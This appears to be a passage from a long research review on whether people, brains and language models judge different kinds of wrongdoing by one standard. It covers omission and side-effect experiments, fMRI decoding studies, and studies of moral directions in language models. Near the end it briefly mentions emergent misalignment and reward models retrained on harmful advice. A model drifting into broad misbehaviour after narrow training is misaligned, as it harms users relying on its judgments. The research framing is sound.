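DeScioli, Asao and Kurzban (2012) avoided the question of what counts as harm by studying two other distinctions. People usually judge it worse to kill someone than to let them die, and worse to use a death as a means to an end than to accept it as a side effect. In one version of the trolley problem, a bystander can save five people by diverting a train onto a loop. According to the legal scholar John Mikhail, 52% of people found this impermissible when a man's body would stop the train, and 38% when a heavy object would stop it but a man stood in front of it. If one system computes wrongness, the same distinctions should appear for offenses that have nothing to do with killing. Their paper, *Omissions and Byproducts across Moral Domains*, tested this prediction on theft, sex, cannibalism, flag-burning and other offenses.

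In the first experiment, 151 students read two versions of each of 12 offenses, one an act and the other an omission. In the act version of buying sex, a man pays a masseuse $20 extra for oral sex. In the omission version, he gives her a $20 tip, she begins, and he doesn't stop her. The students rated how wrong each version was on a scale from 0 to 100, on which a noise disturbance was 1 and a fatal stabbing was 35. For each offense, the researchers left out students who found neither version wrong. The remaining students rated the omission significantly less wrong for 11 of the offenses. They also rated it less wrong for marijuana use, but not significantly.

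Two further experiments compared wrongs committed as a means to a goal with wrongs committed as a side effect. In one pair of stories, Tina takes heroin pills to relieve a backache. Tracy wants aspirin, but her two aspirin pills are mixed up with two heroin pills that look the same, so she takes all four. The side-effect version got a significantly lower rating for six of the 12 offenses among 95 students, and for eight in an online sample of 183 people (197 according to the paper's tables). The online participants also had to say which version was worse, and most chose the means version for all 12.

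The table covers the nine offenses used in both the omission experiment and the online experiment. The middle columns show how the average rating changed, as a percentage of the rating for the act or the means.

| Offense | Omission instead of act | Side effect instead of means | Chose means as worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of $20 | −49% | −15% | 86% |
| Cheating on an exam | −37% | −41% | 87% |
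| Flag-burning | −41% | −27% | 91% |
| Euthanasia | −28% | −12% | 82% |
| Child pornography | −16% | −27% | 91% |
| Selling sex | −46% | −8% | 68% |
| Buying sex | −42% | +1% | 80% |
| Group sex | −36% | −5% | 58% |
| Cannibalism | −38% | +6% | 63% |

The omission results are the best evidence for a common process. Dungan and Young cite the study as showing a weaker omission effect for purity violations, and the gap between ratings of acts and omissions was slightly smaller for the four sexual offenses (3.8 points) than for the other eight (4.8). But people also considered the sexual offenses less wrong on average. As a percentage of the rating for the act, the gap averages 35% for the sexual offenses and 36% for the others, so the difference that Dungan and Young point to depends on measuring the gap in points rather than as a percentage.

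The side-effect results are less uniform. The last four offenses in the table showed no reliable difference in ratings, and none in the smaller student sample either. All four concern sex or eating human flesh, as do six of the 12 offenses in the online experiment. If the four offenses without an effect were a random draw from the 12, the probability that all four would come from that group is 15/495, or 3%. This is weak evidence of a real difference between domains, because the grouping was suggested by the results. The other two offenses in the group, adultery and child pornography, did show the effect, and the stories differed in many ways besides moral domain.

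When forced to choose, 63% of people picked the means version of cannibalism as worse. DeScioli and colleagues argue that people who saw no moral difference would have split evenly. But people who have to pick one of two nearly identical stories will look for anything that separates them. The choices show that most people can apply the distinction to cannibalism when a question calls for it, but the ratings suggest that they don't usually do so unprompted.

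Even if the effects were exactly the same for every wrong, people could still be using several moral standards. DeScioli and colleagues conclude that a single system computes wrongness, because separate systems would have had to evolve the same patterns independently. However, separate systems could produce the same patterns by relying on a shared general ability to work out what someone caused and intended. People also use that ability outside morality, such as when deciding whether a player lost a match through bad luck. Tanwar and Atanasova's reward models similarly shared many active neurons but still scored refusals in opposite ways.

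### Where intent matters less

People seem to weigh intent differently for different kinds of wrong. Dungan and Young describe a 2011 study in which Liane Young and Rebecca Saxe found that intent mattered more to how wrong people judged an act when it was harmful than when it was impure. In other studies, people's anger at harmful acts depended on whether the act was intentional, but their disgust at impure acts did not. Brain imaging also suggests that people think more about what the wrongdoer had in mind when they judge harm than when they judge impurity.

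People judge harmful and impure acts differently, which is a problem for the idea that one system treats every wrong alike. But the difference may not come from the moral domain itself. Dungan and Young point out that harmful acts usually affect someone else, while impure acts often affect the person who commits them. In their laboratory's experiments, people judged acts against oneself as impure and acts against others as harmful, whether the act was cutting or splashing urine. Intent also mattered less when people judged acts against oneself. A single system that took account of who suffers could produce much of the apparent difference between harm and purity.

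People judged harmful acts more harshly when the person responsible belonged to another group, but judged impure acts more harshly when that person belonged to their own. To explain this, Dungan and Young propose that purity rules protect people and their own groups from contamination. The result is harder to reconcile with a single standard of harm, unless people think an impure act does more damage when it happens within their own group.

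### Honesty across situations

A person may also apply the same standard inconsistently from one situation to another. Between 1928 and 1930, Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May published studies in which they gave about 11,000 schoolchildren chances to cheat, lie and steal without apparent risk of being caught. The children could, for example, copy from an answer key or exaggerate their results in an athletic contest. The average correlation between different tests of honesty was only about 0.23. Hartshorne and May concluded that honesty consists largely of situation-specific habits rather than one general trait.

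By the arcsine formula used earlier for reward models, a correlation of 0.23 means that the more honest of two children on one test would also be the more honest on another about 57% of the time. But a single test is a noisy measure. If all the tests had a correlation of 0.23 with one another, the expected correlation between the totals of two sets of nine tests would be

9 × 0.23 / (1 + 8 × 0.23) = 0.73.

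Of two children, the one who was more honest on one set of tests would then also be more honest on the other about 76% of the time. The same data can therefore show both that children are inconsistent from one test to the next and that they differ reliably in their average honesty.

Roger Burton reanalyzed Hartshorne and May's data in 1963, using only the more reliable tests, and found a general factor that explained roughly 35 to 43% of the variation. He argued that they had gone too far in treating honesty as specific to situations. But a factor of that size is compatible with quite weak correlations between the tests. If six tests all had a correlation of 0.23 with one another, the first factor would explain (1 + 5 × 0.23) / 6, or 36%, of the variation.

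These studies measure behavior, and a child who cheats may still judge cheating to be wrong. They also test a single value in different settings, which is closer to changing the subject area than to changing the value. If children's honesty varies this much between an exam and a sports contest, a low correlation between honesty and kindness would not by itself show that the two depend on different standards. The comparison would need several tests of each value.

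### Whether learning carries over

In the experiments on omissions, intent and perceived harm, researchers measured judgments that people already had, so the correlations and shared effects do not show what happens when someone's standard changes. The researchers did not train people in one moral domain and test them in another, whereas Bai and colleagues did this with reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness.

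Landy and Bartels (2018) told people about someone's past behavior and asked how likely that person was to behave in other ways, then used the answers to map how people think moral violations are related. This measures what people expect of wrongdoers, but someone may expect a thief to lie as well and still judge theft and lying by different standards.

The omission effect would suit a training experiment. Researchers could give people feedback on dozens of theft cases, telling them each time that letting the theft happen was as bad as committing it. They could then ask the same people to rate sexual offenses, flag-burning and injuries without feedback. If one system computes wrongness, the gap between acts and omissions should shrink for those cases too. If each domain has its own system, the gap should shrink mainly for theft.

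People might also work out which answers the experimenter wants and give them on every question. To test this, a comparison group could get the same feedback about mistakes with no moral significance, such as failing to correct a wrong note in a rehearsal. If that training changed their moral ratings just as much, the carryover would reflect a general rule about omissions or a wish to please the experimenter, rather than a system specific to morality.

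## Brain imaging of judgments about harm, dishonesty and impurity

Ratings record people's moral judgments but not how they reached them, so some researchers have scanned people's brains while they judge. If one system judges all wrongs, some of the same activity should appear whether the story is about an injury, a lie or incest. Imaging studies have found a shared network, but also clear differences in activity between kinds of wrong. Both findings are hard to interpret, because a story about incest differs from a story about theft in much more than the moral rule it breaks.

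### What functional imaging measures

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood oxygen, which follow nerve cell activity by a few seconds. The scanner divides the brain into small blocks called voxels, often about 3 mm across. Researchers can average the signal over an area and compare the averages for two kinds of story. They can also train a program called a decoder to recognize the kind of story from the pattern across voxels. Suppose two neighboring voxels have signals of 3 and 1 during stories about harm, and 1 and 3 during stories about lies. The average is 2 in both cases, so comparing averages would show no difference, but a decoder could tell the stories apart.

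### Three kinds of wrong in the same people

In *Is Morality Unified?* (2011), Parkinson, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues scanned 38 adults as they read 14 stories about physical harm, 14 about dishonesty, 14 about disgusting sexual acts and 14 neutral ones. Each story scrolled past in 22 seconds, and the reader then pressed a button for "wrong" or "not wrong". The researchers had chosen the stories in pilot tests with 75 people. For a dishonesty story, for example, at least 80% had to agree that it was dishonest, and no more than 20% could call it harmful or disgusting. Between 30% and 70% had to find the act morally wrong, so that the researchers would have verdicts of both kinds to compare.

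| Kind of story | Example | Called wrong in the scanner | Areas more active than for neutral stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | A man punches a friend who keeps distracting him from an urgent paper | 55% | areas linked to understanding actions, such as the supplementary motor area |
| Dishonesty | A woman notices that her bank has credited her with $9 too much and says nothing | 59% | areas linked to thinking about other minds, such as the temporoparietal junction (TPJ) |
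| Disgust | Adult siblings on a camping trip have sex, using birth control | 73% | areas linked to emotion, such as the amygdala |
| Neutral | A woman takes a penny from a bowl left out for customers | 2% | |

The brain comparisons in the table use only the moral stories that each person called wrong. Only one area responded to all three kinds of story. It was a cluster of 28 voxels (about three-quarters of a cubic centimeter) in the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, near the midline behind the upper forehead. It also responded to harmful and dishonest acts that people had called not wrong, so it was not specific to condemnation. Parkinson and colleagues suggest that it helps people think about others, or that it responds to ambiguity, since they had chosen moral stories that divided people and neutral ones that didn't.

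They conclude that distinct systems judge different kinds of wrong. The small overlap is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because an area counted as shared only if it passed a statistical threshold in three separate comparisons. If an area responds to all three kinds of wrong, and a study has an independent 60% chance of detecting each response, the study will detect all three only about 22% of the time (0.6³).

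The comparison with neutral stories could also hide a shared system. Participants judged whether the act was wrong after every story, including the one about the penny. If a shared system assessed every act against the same standard, it would have been active during the neutral stories too, and subtracting that activity would have removed much of its signal.

Comparing acts that people condemned with acts of the same kind that they judged not wrong would avoid this problem. Parkinson and colleagues found no significant differences in that comparison, but they say the study lacked the statistical power for it. The average participant gave only about four to six "not wrong" verdicts for each kind of story.

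### Differences that come from the stories

Much of the difference in brain activity between the three kinds of wrong probably reflects what the stories describe. All 14 disgusting stories are about sexual acts, and some of the areas that responded most to them also respond to erotic material. Parkinson and colleagues attribute the emotion-related activity partly to the wording, since the disgusting stories contain 15 verbs of emotion, compared with four in the harmful stories and five in the dishonest ones. But the count includes "suffers", which eight of the disgusting stories use to say that nobody suffers any ill effects. The verb count is therefore poor evidence that the disgusting stories are more emotional, though participants' ratings show that they are.

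Parkinson and colleagues agree that the brain activity seems to depend more on a story's content and the thinking it requires than on how wrong the act seems. They see this variety as part of what makes moral judgment diverse. However, a person could picture a punch, work out what a liar knows or feel revolted by incest without judging any of these acts. Brain activity could therefore differ at those stages even if people then judged all three acts by a single standard.

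An earlier study by Jana Schaich Borg and colleagues (2008) looked at responses to incest and other immoral acts. As Oaten, Stevenson and colleagues (2018) describe it in *Moral Violations and the Experience of Disgust and Anger*, men read about acts involving their sisters, such as sipping a sister's urine, watching her masturbate or killing her child. The study found overlapping brain activity for disgust at infection and disgust at immoral acts. Oaten and colleagues object that all the stories bring bodily fluids or blood to mind, which could produce the overlap without any moral judgment.

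To test this, they scanned 22 people reading pairs of sentences with the same disgusting content, only one of which described a moral violation. In one pair, the first sentence has someone deliberately drop a cockroach on a person's plate, and the second has a cockroach run across the plate by itself. The overlap with ordinary disgust came from the cockroaches and dirt in the sentences, not from the violations. After subtracting the activity for the matched sentences without violations, the remaining activity looked more like a response to moral violations that cause anger, such as stealing from a church collection box.

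In a pilot study, a separate group of 20 students rated the immoral versions as more disgusting than the matched ones. People may therefore use the word "disgusting" partly to express anger. But with 22 participants, the scans could have missed a small additional disgust response. The participants also read the sentences without judging them, so the experiment shows how content affects brain activity but not how people reach a verdict.

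### Shared areas with different patterns

Frederic Hopp, René Weber and colleagues (2023) looked for both kinds of evidence in a *Nature Human Behaviour* study. They scanned 64 people who rated short descriptions of acts that violated one of the moral foundations, such as cheating on a test, or only broke a convention, such as drinking coffee with a spoon. According to Neuroscience News' *Decoding Morality*, the moral violations produced more activity in the medial prefrontal cortex, the TPJ and the posterior cingulate, which people also use to think about other minds. Participants took longer to rate the moral violations, so some of the extra activity could reflect longer or harder thinking that isn't specific to morality.

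A decoder could also reliably identify which moral foundation an act violated, using activity patterns spread over much of the brain. Hopp compares this with how houses and faces activate the same part of the visual system in different patterns. The researchers conclude that moral judgments share brain areas but are not unified.

The decoding result does not show that people use several standards. Suppose the pattern in some area during a story is

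pattern = c + w · v,

where c depends on the kind of act, w is how wrong the person finds it, and v is a pattern that is the same for all wrongs. A decoder can identify the kind of act from c even though the brain represents wrongness in exactly the same way every time. Lauer (2025) shows how little moral judgment such decoding may require. Using scans of 30 people who looked at 120 pictures, he could tell apart every pair among ten moral categories from the occipital lobe alone, which mainly processes what people see.

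In the 2023 study, liberals and conservatives showed different brain responses to violations of the same foundations. The two groups may judge by different standards, or they may apply the same process but find some acts more or less wrong, which would change only w in the formula. Comparing liberals and conservatives who gave an act the same rating would help distinguish these explanations.

Wasserman, Chakroff and colleagues (2017), in *Illuminating the conceptual structure of the space of moral violations*, scanned 39 people as they read 24 stories about harm, 24 about impurity and 12 neutral ones. Half of the harm stories described physical harm and half psychological harm. Half of the impurity stories were about incest, and the rest were about contamination, such as drinking human blood. For each small region of the brain, the researchers correlated the patterns of activity for every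 pair of stories, then estimated which kinds of pair were most alike.

Brain activity patterns for harm and impurity resembled each other in the temporal lobes, around the temporoparietal junction (TPJ), in a small medial prefrontal area and in the precuneus, which lies toward the back of the brain near the midline. Patterns for different harmful acts resembled one another mainly in the precuneus, whether the harm was physical or psychological. Patterns for different impure acts resembled one another in more areas, especially the left inferior frontal gyrus, but these areas were mostly different for incest and contamination.

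These results don't establish a separate area for harm. In the precuneus, the patterns for different harmful acts were most similar at a point only about 7 mm from where the patterns for harmful and impure acts were most similar. Wasserman and colleagues suggest that the processing of all moral stories may converge there, perhaps because the precuneus combines information about people, actions and places. The incest stories involve two willing partners and the contamination stories usually involve one person, which could explain why their patterns differed.

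Each story had an accidental and an intentional version. In one story, two half siblings sleep together after their third date, and the reader learns either that they only found out afterwards that they were related or that they already knew. Intent strongly affected how wrong the acts seemed, raising the average rating by 0.9 to 2.0 points on a scale from 1 to 4, depending on the type of act. Stories about the same type of act had similar patterns of brain activity, but Wasserman and colleagues found no evidence that stories with the same intent did.

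Timing may explain part of this, because the analysis covered all 22 seconds of a trial and participants learned about intent only in the four seconds before the rating began. In other analyses of data from the same project, patterns in the right TPJ differed between intentional and accidental acts. The 22-second patterns are mostly evidence about how people take in a story, because the judgment contributes only at the end.

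### Thinking about other minds

The network active in judgments of all kinds of wrong overlaps heavily with the one people use to work out what others believe and want. Theriault, Waytz and colleagues (2017) found that moral claims shared activity in the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex with statements of preference, but shared no activity with statements of fact. Further analysis suggested that moral claims and preferences overlapped because both make people think about mental states. Since preferences aren't moral judgments, the shared activity can't be specific to judging right and wrong.

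A shared network, like the shared omission effect, could therefore come from a general ability to work out what people intended, which is compatible with several moral standards. Greene and Young (2020) conclude that many brain systems shape moral thinking and that none found so far appears to be specifically moral.

Even the claim that activity in an area reflects thinking about minds is uncertain. Parkinson and colleagues list several other explanations for the TPJ activity during their dishonest stories, including shifts of attention and distinguishing oneself from others. Suppose an area is active in 80% of tasks that involve thinking about minds and in 40% of tasks that don't, and that half of all tasks involve it. Seeing activity in the area then raises the probability that a person is thinking about minds from 50% to only

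0.8 / (0.8 + 0.4) = 67%.

### Predicting wrongness from one kind of act to another

A better test for a common standard is to train a decoder on how wrong people find one kind of act and then apply it to another kind. This checks whether v, the pattern for wrongness, is the same for both. Hopp, Youk and colleagues did this in *A sensitive and specific neural signature robustly predicts graded computations*, a 2025 preprint. The table shows the average within-person correlation between the decoder's predictions and the person's ratings.

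| Acts tested | Trained on physical harm | Trained on unfairness | Trained on impurity | Trained on disloyalty | Trained on all kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.06 | 0.77 |
| Emotional harm | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Unfairness | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.90 |
| Restricting liberty | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.29 | −0.32 | 0.90 |
| Disloyalty | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.77 |
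| Defying authority | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.85 |
| Impurity | 0.57 | 0.21 | 0.43 | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Breaking conventions | −0.05 | −0.09 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.20 |

The decoder trained on physical harm predicted the wrongness of impure acts better than the decoder trained on impurity. Across all seven moral decoders, including three that the table omits or shows only in part, the correlation averaged 0.31 for the kind of act used in training and 0.22 for the other moral kinds. This is the best imaging evidence that the brain represents the wrongness of different acts in a similar way. The failures are harder to interpret. For example, the disloyalty decoder gave reversed predictions for acts that restrict liberty, but it also predicted the wrongness of disloyal acts poorly, so it may not have learned much.

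The decoder trained on all kinds of act did much better, probably in part because it had more data. Hopp and colleagues tested it on new samples from Santa Barbara, Duke University and Amsterdam. Across all the stories, its average response correlated with average wrongness ratings at 0.55 in the new Santa Barbara sample and 0.60 in the Amsterdam one. Within a single kind of act, however, it reliably ranked only the impure acts by wrongness in these two samples (0.79 and 0.51). For harm, unfairness and restricting liberty, the correlations were all positive but averaged only 0.21. Some of its overall success may therefore come from distinguishing kinds of act that people tend to find more or less wrong, without measuring how wrong each act is.

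Unpleasantness could also explain some of the transfer between kinds of act. Hopp and colleagues applied a decoder that other researchers had trained to predict how bad people feel when they look at unpleasant pictures. Although it had never been trained on moral judgments, its predictions had average within-person correlations of 0.41 to 0.79 with wrongness ratings in the four samples. The wrongness decoder did not predict feelings about the pictures (the correlation was only 0.02), so it must respond to something besides unpleasantness. But a decoder that partly tracked bad feelings would carry over from injury to incest even if people judged the two by different standards.

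*The Moral Foundations MRI Collection* (Hopp, Youk and colleagues, 2026) provides scans of 152 people who rated the same set of stories, so other researchers can now examine these explanations. A useful check would be to compare acts that are equally unpleasant to read about but differ in how wrong people find them.

### Holding the content fixed

Researchers can rule out differences in content by asking two questions about the same material. In *Moral and perceptual conflict processing are implemented by distinct brain activation*, Zhu, Grueschow and colleagues (2026) showed participants pairs of pictures. In some blocks, participants chose the picture with the worse moral violation, and in others they chose the one that covered more of its frame. The researchers selected and edited the pictures so that size and wrongness were unrelated.

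Moral and size choices were both slower and less accurate when the two pictures were close on the relevant quality, and the same mathematical model of decision-making fitted both. But the brain activity that tracked this closeness differed between the two kinds of choice, and in the temporoparietal junction (TPJ) it changed in opposite directions. Both kinds of choice used the same pictures, so the pictures' content can't explain the difference, although people may have looked at different details when judging morality and size.

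Zhu and colleagues compared moral judgment with judgment of size, so their results do not show whether people judge lies and impurity differently. The same method could test this. Participants could read about one act, such as a man secretly serving meat to his vegetarian guests, and judge how dishonest it was in some blocks and how impure it was in others. Any difference in brain activity between the two questions would have to come from how people evaluated the act or what they attended to, because the act would be the same.

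### Someone who had learned only one kind of wrong

The competing interpretations lead to different predictions about a person who has learned to judge injuries but never learned that lying or incest is wrong.

| Imaging result | Possible explanation | Prediction for this person |
|---|---|---|
| Activity differs between kinds of wrong | Separate systems judge them | No reliable verdicts on lies or incest |
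| Activity differs between kinds of wrong | The stories differ in content | The same differences in activity, whatever the verdicts |
| All kinds of wrong activate one network | It applies a common standard | Verdicts on lies and incest much like other people's |
| All kinds of wrong activate one network | It works out what people think and want | Understands what a liar intended, but may not see lying as wrong |

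None of the imaging studies tested these predictions, because the participants were adults who already had opinions about every kind of act in the stories. Even the decoder trained only on physical harm used scans of people who had also learned about impurity. Its success shows that the brain patterns for the two kinds of wrong are similar in people who know both, but does not show that people would learn anything about one from learning about the other.

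The training experiment suggested for the omission effect, with feedback only on theft cases, would come closer to testing whether learned judgments carry over to other values. Scans before and after the training could show whether the brain patterns for other wrongs changed in the same way as those for theft. Adults would already have moral views, so the experiment would show how people extend a new rule, which may differ from how children first learn right from wrong.

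## Whether language models keep moral, grammatical and economic value apart

Zhu and colleagues asked people in a brain scanner different questions about the same material, and Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) did the same with language models in *Value Entanglement*. The models rated how moral an act was, how grammatical the sentence describing it was, and how much an object mentioned in passing was worth. Many models rated sentences about immoral acts as less grammatical and the objects in them as worth less, though the strongest models did neither. A general sense of good and bad can therefore affect a model's ratings of values unrelated to morality.

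### The same acts with different grammar and prices

The researchers chose 17 acts (seven good, three neutral and seven bad), ranging from donating a kidney to attacking a crowd. They wrote four versions of a sentence about each act, from one with no errors to one with at least four, for a total of 68 sentences. About 40 people rated the morality of each sentence from −10 to 10, and a separate group rated its grammar. The average morality and grammar ratings had a correlation of only 0.05, so the morality of the act had almost no effect on how people judged the grammar.

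A second set of 68 sentences combines the same acts with objects at four price levels. In one sentence, a person sells counterfeit cancer medicine next to a $25 IKEA clock, and in another, next to a $56,250 Patek Philippe clock. The correlation between moral ratings and prices was again 0.05. But these are retail prices, and nobody asked people to estimate them. People might give lower estimates when an object appears in a story about wrongdoing, so only the grammar test compares models with people.

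The table shows correlations for nine of the 34 language models. A perfect rater would have values near 0.05 in the two morality columns and near 1 in the other two. The last column uses the logarithm of the price.

| Model | Grammar ratings with people's moral ratings | Grammar ratings with people's grammar ratings | Price ratings with the model's moral ratings | Price ratings with actual prices |
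|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.45 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.30 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0.39 | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.15 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.81 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.31 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0.09 | 0.96 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.09 | 0.96 | 0.05 | 0.89 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.07 | 0.96 | 0.03 | 0.95 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.06 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.94 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.09 | 0.96 | −0.01 | 0.96 |

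Qwen2.5 7B's own moral and grammar ratings had a correlation of 0.46. It rated the grammar of "I abandoned my children at a rest stop because they were being difficult" at −3.77, while people rated it 8.22. It gave 9.29 to "I used my retirement saving to fund clean water projects in drought-stricken villages". Cho and colleagues present both sentences as perfectly grammatical, but "saving" should be "savings", and people rated the sentence with that error only 4.95.

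The model's price ratings were worse. By the arcsine formula, a correlation of 0.73 means that of two objects, the one in the more moral sentence got the higher price rating about 76% of the time. The object that cost more got the higher rating only about 60% of the time.

Whether a model's parameters are public doesn't explain whether it kept grammar separate from morality. The newer closed models all did, but so did the open GPT-OSS models, and GPT-3.5, which is also closed, did not. Size doesn't explain the differences either, since the number of parameters was almost uncorrelated with entanglement on either test.

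### Accurate moral ratings

Grammar and price did not distort the models' moral ratings, although morality distorted their other ratings. Every model's moral ratings correlated with people's at 0.91 or higher, and most reached 0.98. The models' moral ratings correlated with people's grammar ratings at 0.04 to 0.09, about the same as people's own moral ratings did.

The acts are so far apart morally that a judge could reach a correlation of 0.98 on the flawless sentences using just three scores, one each for good, neutral and bad acts. The ratings therefore show that the models can sort extreme acts, not that they make fine moral distinctions. Cho and colleagues suggest that training may emphasize morality more than grammatical or economic value. Testing acts that are only slightly good or bad would show whether moral ratings stay unaffected when the moral question is harder.

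### Price ratings and knowledge of prices

Across the 34 models, the more closely price ratings followed actual prices, the less they followed morality, with a correlation of about −0.83. Part of this is unavoidable because morality and price are almost unrelated in these sentences. The squares of the two correlations therefore can't add up to much more than 1, so a high correlation with one limits the correlation with the other. Still, the pattern suggests that when a model lacks the price of an item such as a Meissen cup, its rating may reflect a general impression of the sentence instead. This isn't inevitable, since the price ratings from GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 were only moderately accurate but had no correlation with morality.

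The wording of the question may have contributed. The researchers prompted models to "rate the sentence in terms of the value" of the object, which a weak model could interpret as a request to rate the sentence itself. When the researchers added a definition of economic value that excluded moral and emotional connotations, the correlation was no longer significant in 14 of the 19 models that had shown it. In OLMo 3.1 32B, it fell from 0.89 to 0.01. A similar definition of grammar removed the significant correlation in only 5 of 11 models.

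Step-by-step reasoning before each rating worked better. With it, none of the 11 models showed significant entanglement on grammar, and only four of the 19 did on price. Adding a few rated examples to the prompt helped little, and in Qwen2.5 7B it even raised the correlation on grammar from 0.48 to 0.72. Most of these models can therefore tell the values apart, but often fail to when they answer without reasoning first. An ordinary reward model also gives its score without writing out any reasoning.

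### Pleasantness and improbable sentences

Good acts are usually pleasant to read about and bad ones unpleasant, so the models may have responded to pleasantness instead of morality. To check this, Cho and colleagues wrote 17 morally neutral scenes, from the first warm day after a long winter to a rotting rat behind a cupboard. They combined these scenes with grammatical errors and with the objects from the price test.

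In the 11 entangled models, grammar ratings had an average correlation of 0.18 with pleasantness, compared with 0.37 with morality. Pleasantness mattered more for price ratings, which correlated significantly with it in eight of the 19 models. In Qwen2.5 7B, price ratings correlated more strongly with pleasantness (0.85) than with morality (0.73).

In a second check, the researchers added pleasant details to immoral scenes and unpleasant details to moral ones. In Claude Opus 4.8's ratings, this reduced the correlation between morality and pleasantness from 1.00 to 0.57 in the grammar set and 0.67 in the price set. With pleasantness held constant, Qwen2.5 7B's moral ratings still correlated with its grammar ratings (0.30) and its price ratings (0.46).

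Morality therefore seems to have its own effect, at least in this model. The first check probably exaggerates how much weaker the effect of pleasantness is, because a dead rat is much less upsetting than a massacre, and a narrower range of pleasantness would by itself lower the correlations.

A language model assigns a probability to any text, and sentences with errors are less probable. When the researchers held this probability constant, the correlation between Qwen2.5 7B's moral and grammar ratings was still 0.49, so unusual wording doesn't explain the grammar result.

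### Finding a direction for a value

Cho and colleagues then looked for the overlap inside the models, using directions like those for Schwartz's values. At each layer, they recorded the network's list of numbers at the last token of 48 sentences about good acts and 48 about bad ones, none of them from the test. They averaged each group and subtracted:

d = average for good acts − average for bad acts.

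Dividing d by its length gives a direction of length 1, written d̂. If a new sentence has the list x, its projection is

p = d̂ · x,

which multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. The higher p is, the further the sentence lies toward the good side. The researchers found a grammar direction from correct and incorrect sentences in the same way, and a price direction from expensive and cheap things.

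Suppose a network represented each sentence with only two numbers, which averaged (3, 1) for good acts and (−1, −2) for bad ones. Then d = (4, 3), its length is 5, and d̂ = (0.8, 0.6). A new sentence at (2, 1) has a moral projection of 0.8 × 2 + 0.6 × 1 = 2.2.

As a check, Cho and colleagues projected 464 other acts onto the moral direction, and the projections correlated with people's moral ratings. The direction was unrelated to the size of animals or the temperature of US states. In Qwen2.5 7B, the moral and grammar projections of the 68 test sentences correlated at up to 0.75. The moral projection at that layer depended on the act but not on the number of errors, while the grammar projection depended on both, which matches the asymmetry in the ratings.

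The price direction fits the ratings less well. In the same model, moral and price projections had a correlation of 0.37 at layer 9 but −0.80 at layer 17. The negative correlation would suggest higher price ratings in immoral scenes, but the model gave lower ones. The direction may also capture more than price, since the expensive examples were items like superyachts, while the cheap ones included a rocking horse and a paper airplane.

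The overlap appeared in models both before and after they were trained to follow instructions, so preference training can't be its only source. Cho and colleagues suggest that it comes partly from ordinary language, in which people call deeds, sentences and objects "good".

They also suspect that the closed models have overlapping representations that later processing corrects. Their evidence comes from embedding models by OpenAI and Google, which turn a text into a list of numbers for uses such as search. But these are separate networks from the closed models, and projections onto the grammar direction in OpenAI's embedding model correlated at only 0.14 with people's grammar ratings, so that direction is weak evidence about whether grammar and morality overlap.

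### Removing the moral direction

To find out whether the moral direction affects the ratings, Cho and colleagues changed the network's numbers while it was producing them:

x′ = x − α · p · d̂.

With α = 1, this removes the moral component. In the example above, (2, 1) becomes (0.24, −0.32), which has a projection of 0. But α = 1 did not give reliable results even for moral ratings, so the researchers used α = 2, which reverses the moral component instead of removing it. The sentence in the example then moves to (−1.52, −1.64), with a projection of −2.2.

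In Qwen2.5 7B, the reversal reduced the correlation between the model's moral ratings and people's from 0.92 to 0.68, and it left ratings of unrelated qualities such as animal size unchanged. Grammar ratings became more accurate, and the correlation between price ratings and actual prices rose from 0.20 to 0.55 at the layer where the reversal worked best. Gemma-2 9B and Mistral-Small 24B gave similar results, which is good evidence that moral information interferes with judgments of grammar and price.

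The researchers don't know why they needed the double strength, but suggest that the network may represent morality redundantly. This would also explain why a reversal made the other ratings more accurate. Suppose a price rating is

a · price + b · morality.

Changing the plus sign to a minus would make the model favor objects in immoral scenes by the same amount, so its ratings would be no more accurate. But if the network carries moral information in several directions, reversing one would partly cancel the others and reduce the total distortion. Removing several moral directions at normal strength would test this explanation.

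Cho and colleagues suspect that such overlap also causes emergent misalignment, because training that changes a shared direction would change several judgments at once. They have not tested this, and the geometric changes in reward models retrained on harmful advice could have other causes.

### Whether moral domains are separate inside models

Morality, grammar and price have little in common, so a model that separates them might still treat all moral values as one. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) looked for directions that represent the five domains of moral foundations theory in 14 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They used over 200 short scenarios for each domain and about as many in which someone broke only a social norm. To test the directions, they projected onto them Reddit posts that people had labeled with a single domain.

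All five domains were distinguishable from social norms even in the seven models without instruction training. The projections overlapped a great deal, though Yu and colleagues describe the domains as highly separable. In a typical one of these models, a post about authority, the clearest domain, had a higher projection than a non-moral post 61% of the time, where chance is 50%. For loyalty, the figure was 56%. These figures are somewhat too high because they come from the best layer for each domain.

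Loyalty and authority nearly coincided in all 14 models. Purity was distinct from the other domains in 12 models. Fairness was closer to authority than to care in 12 models, although the theory groups fairness with care.

Yu and colleagues think the separation supports the view that morality has several dimensions and is not only about harm. But a direction for purity, like a brain decoder for kinds of wrongdoing, may only identify a text's topic. Some of the underlying patterns seem to match ordinary topics. For example, one that they linked to purity in a Llama model responded to texts about the religious education of Christian children.

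The researchers also added each direction to a model's activity while it answered a moral questionnaire. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and domain, agreement with that domain's items rose steadily as they added the direction more strongly. They scored each direction only on items from its own domain, so a direction that increased agreement with every moral statement would also have passed this test.

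Combining the two studies' methods would address the question more directly. Researchers could subtract a model's representations of bad acts from those of good acts within one domain, such as care, and then check whether the resulting direction separates right from wrong in another, such as purity.

### Which training examples support a new judgment

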